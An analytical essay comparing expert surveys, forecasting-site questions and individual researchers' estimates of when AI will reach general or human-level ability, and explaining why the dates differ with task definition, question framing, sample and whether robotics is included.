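Most AI researchers know at least some of the evidence from experiments, tests and products, but they draw very different conclusions from it. Their answers also depend heavily on which task they are asked about. In early 2022 Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, emailed people with papers at the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, two of the largest in machine learning. Gates interviewed 86 of them by video for 40 to 60 minutes each. One of the main questions was when, if ever, an AI would have the mental abilities to be a chief executive. Some said within 50 years, others said 50 to 200 years or longer, and some said never.

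The anonymous computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig*, dated 24 March 2022, thought general AI would take at least 50 years. The interviewee said image and language tools were very successful in limited domains, but "that does not mean that they have scaled to a general AI". One reason was that the tools broke down outside the conditions they were built for, and small changes to an image could make a network give a bizarre answer. Another was that researchers didn't understand what their networks had learned, so they wouldn't know what to do if progress stopped. The interviewee expected that general intelligence would first require agents with bodies, which learn and perceive at the same time.

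The remark about limited domains repeats the first-step objection. It is logically correct, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 50 years instead of 15. The argument about understanding has held up less well, because developers have since made enormous progress without understanding their networks much better. Gates suggested in the interview that this might happen. The interviewee agreed it was possible, and admitted that preferring a different kind of research might be biasing their view.

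Other interviewees also thought that general intelligence would need robotics, perhaps even robots that grew up in surroundings like a person's. Gates's talk does not give the number who thought this. Anyone who agrees with them will see household robots as a step towards general intelligence rather than a separate goal.

David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher in Toronto, gave an office job as his example instead. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2 February 2022), he guessed that in five or ten years expensive systems would do intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well, then said it would probably take 10 or 20 years longer. By 2026 his description fitted programming fairly well, but not law, where every model in the GDPx test scored zero.

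These interviews record opinion from just before the field changed. Gato and several much stronger language models appeared that spring, and ChatGPT followed in November. Most of the interviewees were senior graduate students in the United States or Europe, and most had never thought about what AI would be like in 50 years.

### Whether current approaches are enough

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)'s 2025 report on the future of AI research, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the survey covered 475 people and that 60% expected human-like thinking to need methods that were at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

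The question was about scaling up current approaches, so a negative answer was not necessarily a vote against current methods. Someone who thought that language models needed better memory or much more reinforcement learning could call scaling alone unlikely to work and still expect large neural networks to reach general intelligence. The report's 24 lead researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when developers had only just begun to train models to reason at length, and some respondents may not have counted such training as a current approach.

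Researchers can also doubt that current methods are enough without expecting AGI to be far away. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" (Fortune, 2026). The areas he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. His standard for AGI is very demanding, since it includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

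Some researchers expect AGI soon but doubt that current methods are enough to reach it. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. But 52.4% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% said that current methods were enough and 26.2% said they might be. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to about 118%, at least 18% of respondents must have both expected AGI within five years, or thought it already existed, and said that it takes a breakthrough. The sample is too small to represent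 the field.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 questionnaire, the group told participants to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and added "Think feasibility, not adoption" (AI Impacts, 2022). It asks other participants about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines *could* be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers (AI Impacts).

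In the survey's first round, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059, then 2047, and then 2042 in the round published in September 2026. In that round, the corresponding date for every occupation was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey, reports that the researchers who ran it aren't sure why the two dates are 56 years apart.

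The dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, says that full automation of labor also requires economic deployment. That would explain the later date for occupations, but the definition requires only that the machines could be built.

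A better explanation may be that the two questions make people think of different kinds of work. In earlier rounds, people who got the occupation question first gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a robot operating on a patient may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. If so, part of the 56-year gap arises because the occupation question makes people picture robots, while the task question makes them picture software.

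How people are asked to answer also affects their forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year when the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance by a particular year. Sarma and colleagues say that such differences in framing can move the result by 10 to 15 years. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) cites a survey in which people's estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100 changed by a factor of 750,000 depending on the question's wording.

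### Who gets asked

For the latest round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared.

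Leaving those researchers out probably makes the median later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI abilities. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they chose to work at these companies and often own shares in them, so it is hard to say whose view is better informed.

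*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compares how Anthropic staff and American adults answered the same questions. The table shows the share of each group that expected each of two things by 2030.

| Expected by 2030 | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% of adults |
| AI able to do at least 80% of the respondent's current work | over half | 5% of workers |

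Both groups were much more confident that AI would make the discovery than that it would do most of their own jobs, although most people would consider a Nobel Prize harder. A great discovery requires a system to succeed once in one area, while doing most of a job requires getting many ordinary things right every week. Many Americans also do physical work, which Anthropic's staff mostly don't.

### Leaving out the robot

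*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute deliberately excluded most physical work from its definition of AGI, which was outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast AGI in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

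Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until after that.

The panel's date for non-physical work is later than the 2042 date that AI Impacts got for all tasks, including physical ones, from people who answered more than a year earlier. If physical work were what held AI back, leaving it out should have made the date earlier. But the two samples differ, since the institute's panel includes economists and other experts as well as AI researchers. This is a good reason not to compare surveys as if they differed only in which tasks they covered.

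Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast questions with published rules, allows a somewhat closer comparison. As Gates explains, its "weakly general" question requires one system to pass four tests:

- hold a text conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest in which programs try to pass for human
- score at least 90% on sentences in which a pronoun is ambiguous unless the reader has common sense
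- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- learn to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*

None of these needs a robot, but the question about the "first general AI system" requires the system to control a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from a kit. The system also has to pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and do well on harder exam and programming tests. In late July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were August 2028 for the earlier question and October 2032 for this one, about four years later.

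Language models already do very well on exam and programming tests of this kind, so the four-year gap probably comes from the robot or the longer conversation. The system has to pass every test, so the date depends on the one it passes last. The robot requirement could explain nearly all of the gap if forecasters expect the model car to take longest, but almost none of it if they expect the conversation to. Metaculus could check this by asking the second question again without the robot.

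The median forecast for the first question was 2030 in mid-2022 and has moved by less than two years since then, although language models have improved enormously. Forecasters may be allowing some time for someone to run the tests, since the Loebner contest has not taken place for years.

| What has to happen | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI conference authors, December 2024 | 2042 |
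| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI conference authors, December 2024 | 2098 |
| AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| One system passes four tests without a robot | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| One system passes harder tests and assembles a model car | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |

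None of these questions includes recommenders, which have no human level for a forecaster to put a date on.

One person's date can change with the target, as in a conversation that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, recorded in 2025. Barnett expected that in 10 to 15 years AI would be capable of producing economic growth of 30% a year. He expected the growth itself in 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70% to 80% sure that the capability would lead to it. Erdil thought it would take about 30 years for AI to be able to do any job that a person could do remotely.

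Erdil's reason for expecting 30 years was a version of Moravec's paradox. If people differ enormously in a skill, evolution probably hasn't refined it much, so machines can overtake them fairly easily. He estimated that computer chess needed about 100,000 times more computing power and software efficiency to get from a club player to a world champion. But nearly everyone can pick up objects or change a plan that isn't working, which suggests that evolution has refined these skills heavily. Barnett suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a good test. Erdil admitted exceptions, and said he had seen far less progress in carrying out plans than in mathematics. That was a fair description in 2025, but software agents have since become much better at long tasks, so it is now a weaker reason for expecting 30 years.

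### How far along the field says it is

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated AlphaGo Zero with Yudkowsky, thought researchers would do better to judge past progress than to guess when AI will reach human level. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed in 2012 that the parts of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human level over the previous 20 years. He then asked roughly 15 experts to make the same estimate for their own subfields.

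Researchers' answers varied with the task. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists less than 1% for robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar, 2014), 5% for reasoning by analogy (Melanie Mitchell, 2012) and 20% for language (Claire Cardie, 2013). Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction, such as making a timetable without clashes, had passed human level 20 years earlier.

To turn a fraction *f* into a date, Hanson's method assumes that progress continues at the same speed. If a field covered *f* of the distance in *T* years, the time left is

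*T* × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

With *T* = 20, Cardie's estimate of 20% leaves 80 years, Mitchell's 5% leaves 380, and Dollar's figure leaves a minimum of nearly 2,000. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's experts. The same calculation gave 36 years for the machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey.

Experience explains part of the difference. Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their subfield. In the 2016 survey, only eight people had that much experience, and their answers implied 142 years, compared with 24 years for people with less than ten years' experience. Most respondents thought that progress was speeding up. If they were right, newcomers had mostly seen the period of faster progress, and their answers were a better guide to the years ahead.

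The 2016 answers also contain an inconsistency like the one between tasks and occupations. Answers about progress in machine learning as a whole implied 32 years to human level, while answers about a narrow subfield implied 44, even though the whole field can't reach human level before its parts do.

The method assumes that the endpoint is known, the distance to it can be measured and progress is steady, and any of these assumptions can be wrong. A field that has covered 1% of the distance in 20 years would need another 1,980 at the same speed, but fewer than seven if the total distance covered then doubled every year. Dollar said that progress in grasping was accelerating. The formula put human-level language in about 2093, but language models were writing fluent essays within ten years of Cardie's answer. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* considers several possible reasons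 why estimates based on the fraction of progress made differ so much from the dates experts give, including that both questions are so hard that the answers are meaningless.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave a much larger fraction in 2026. "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there," he said of AGI, in an interview that R&D World quotes. He expected AGI within a couple of years, though he thought it would still be uneven. He described it as doing almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, which excludes physical tasks such as laundry.

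Brockman didn't say where he was measuring from, and any estimate of the time left depends on that. If the first 75% took the ten years or so since OpenAI began, the rest would take about three more years at the same speed. If it took the 70 years since researchers named the field, the rest would take about 23. He may instead have meant that he was 70% to 80% convinced. He said "we're there" after Astra's release in September, so either the last part went very quickly or the figure wasn't a measurement.

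R&D World sets Brockman's remarks against those of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, but Marcus was speaking in October 2025 and wasn't replying to him. Marcus said he had heard for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem. In his view, scaling laws are only observed trends that can end, and the mind has several parts that work in different ways. If he is right that the missing abilities need different methods, progress so far is no guide to the time left. This is a good objection to expressing progress as a percentage. His evidence that scaling was fading is weaker now, since it relied on disappointment with Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and later models have done far better on ARC-AGI and the Remote Labor Index.

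### How earlier forecasts have fared

Surveys on AGI have no track record yet, because none of their main forecasts has come due. Sarma and colleagues consider this one of the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts of smaller milestones do have a record. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which researchers expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026.

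In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* went back to the 2016 survey's 32 milestones and concluded that the researchers had been about right overall. But their forecasts look too cautious or too bold depending on the task. AI was writing school essays three years earlier than they had expected. They had also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and in 2023 none could. The robots in the fleet experiments now fold T-shirts reliably, but take about 40 seconds for each one.

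Erdil said in the 2025 conversation that in November 2023 he had thought a leading AI company might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By 2025 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. Over the same 18 months he had cut his estimate for remote jobs from 40 years to 30. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was already running at more than $40 billion a year.

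Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way". Someone whose timelines keep getting shorter can expect the next one to be shorter too, and should allow for that now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his forecasts often enough to know that he was biased. The AI Impacts median has also moved earlier in every round, but 12 of the 19 years of that shift came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. That looks more like a response to one big surprise than a habit of forecasting too late.

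Some of the boldest forecasts are now about AI research itself, which few of the older surveys treated as the main target. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, as saying in the autumn of 2026 that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would happen in 2027 after all. The most influential new evidence was a November report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, so outsiders can't check the estimate. A system could also speed up AI research a great deal without being able to clear a table, so forecasters who expect that speedup needn't expect table-clearing robots soon.

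Surveys can show what a group of researchers believed at one time, but changes of opinion are hard to measure when different people answer each round. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) matched the answers 49 people gave in the 2016 survey with their answers three years later, apparently the first time anyone had done this for AI. Repeating this with separate questions about office work and housework would show which kind of work researchers had changed their minds about.
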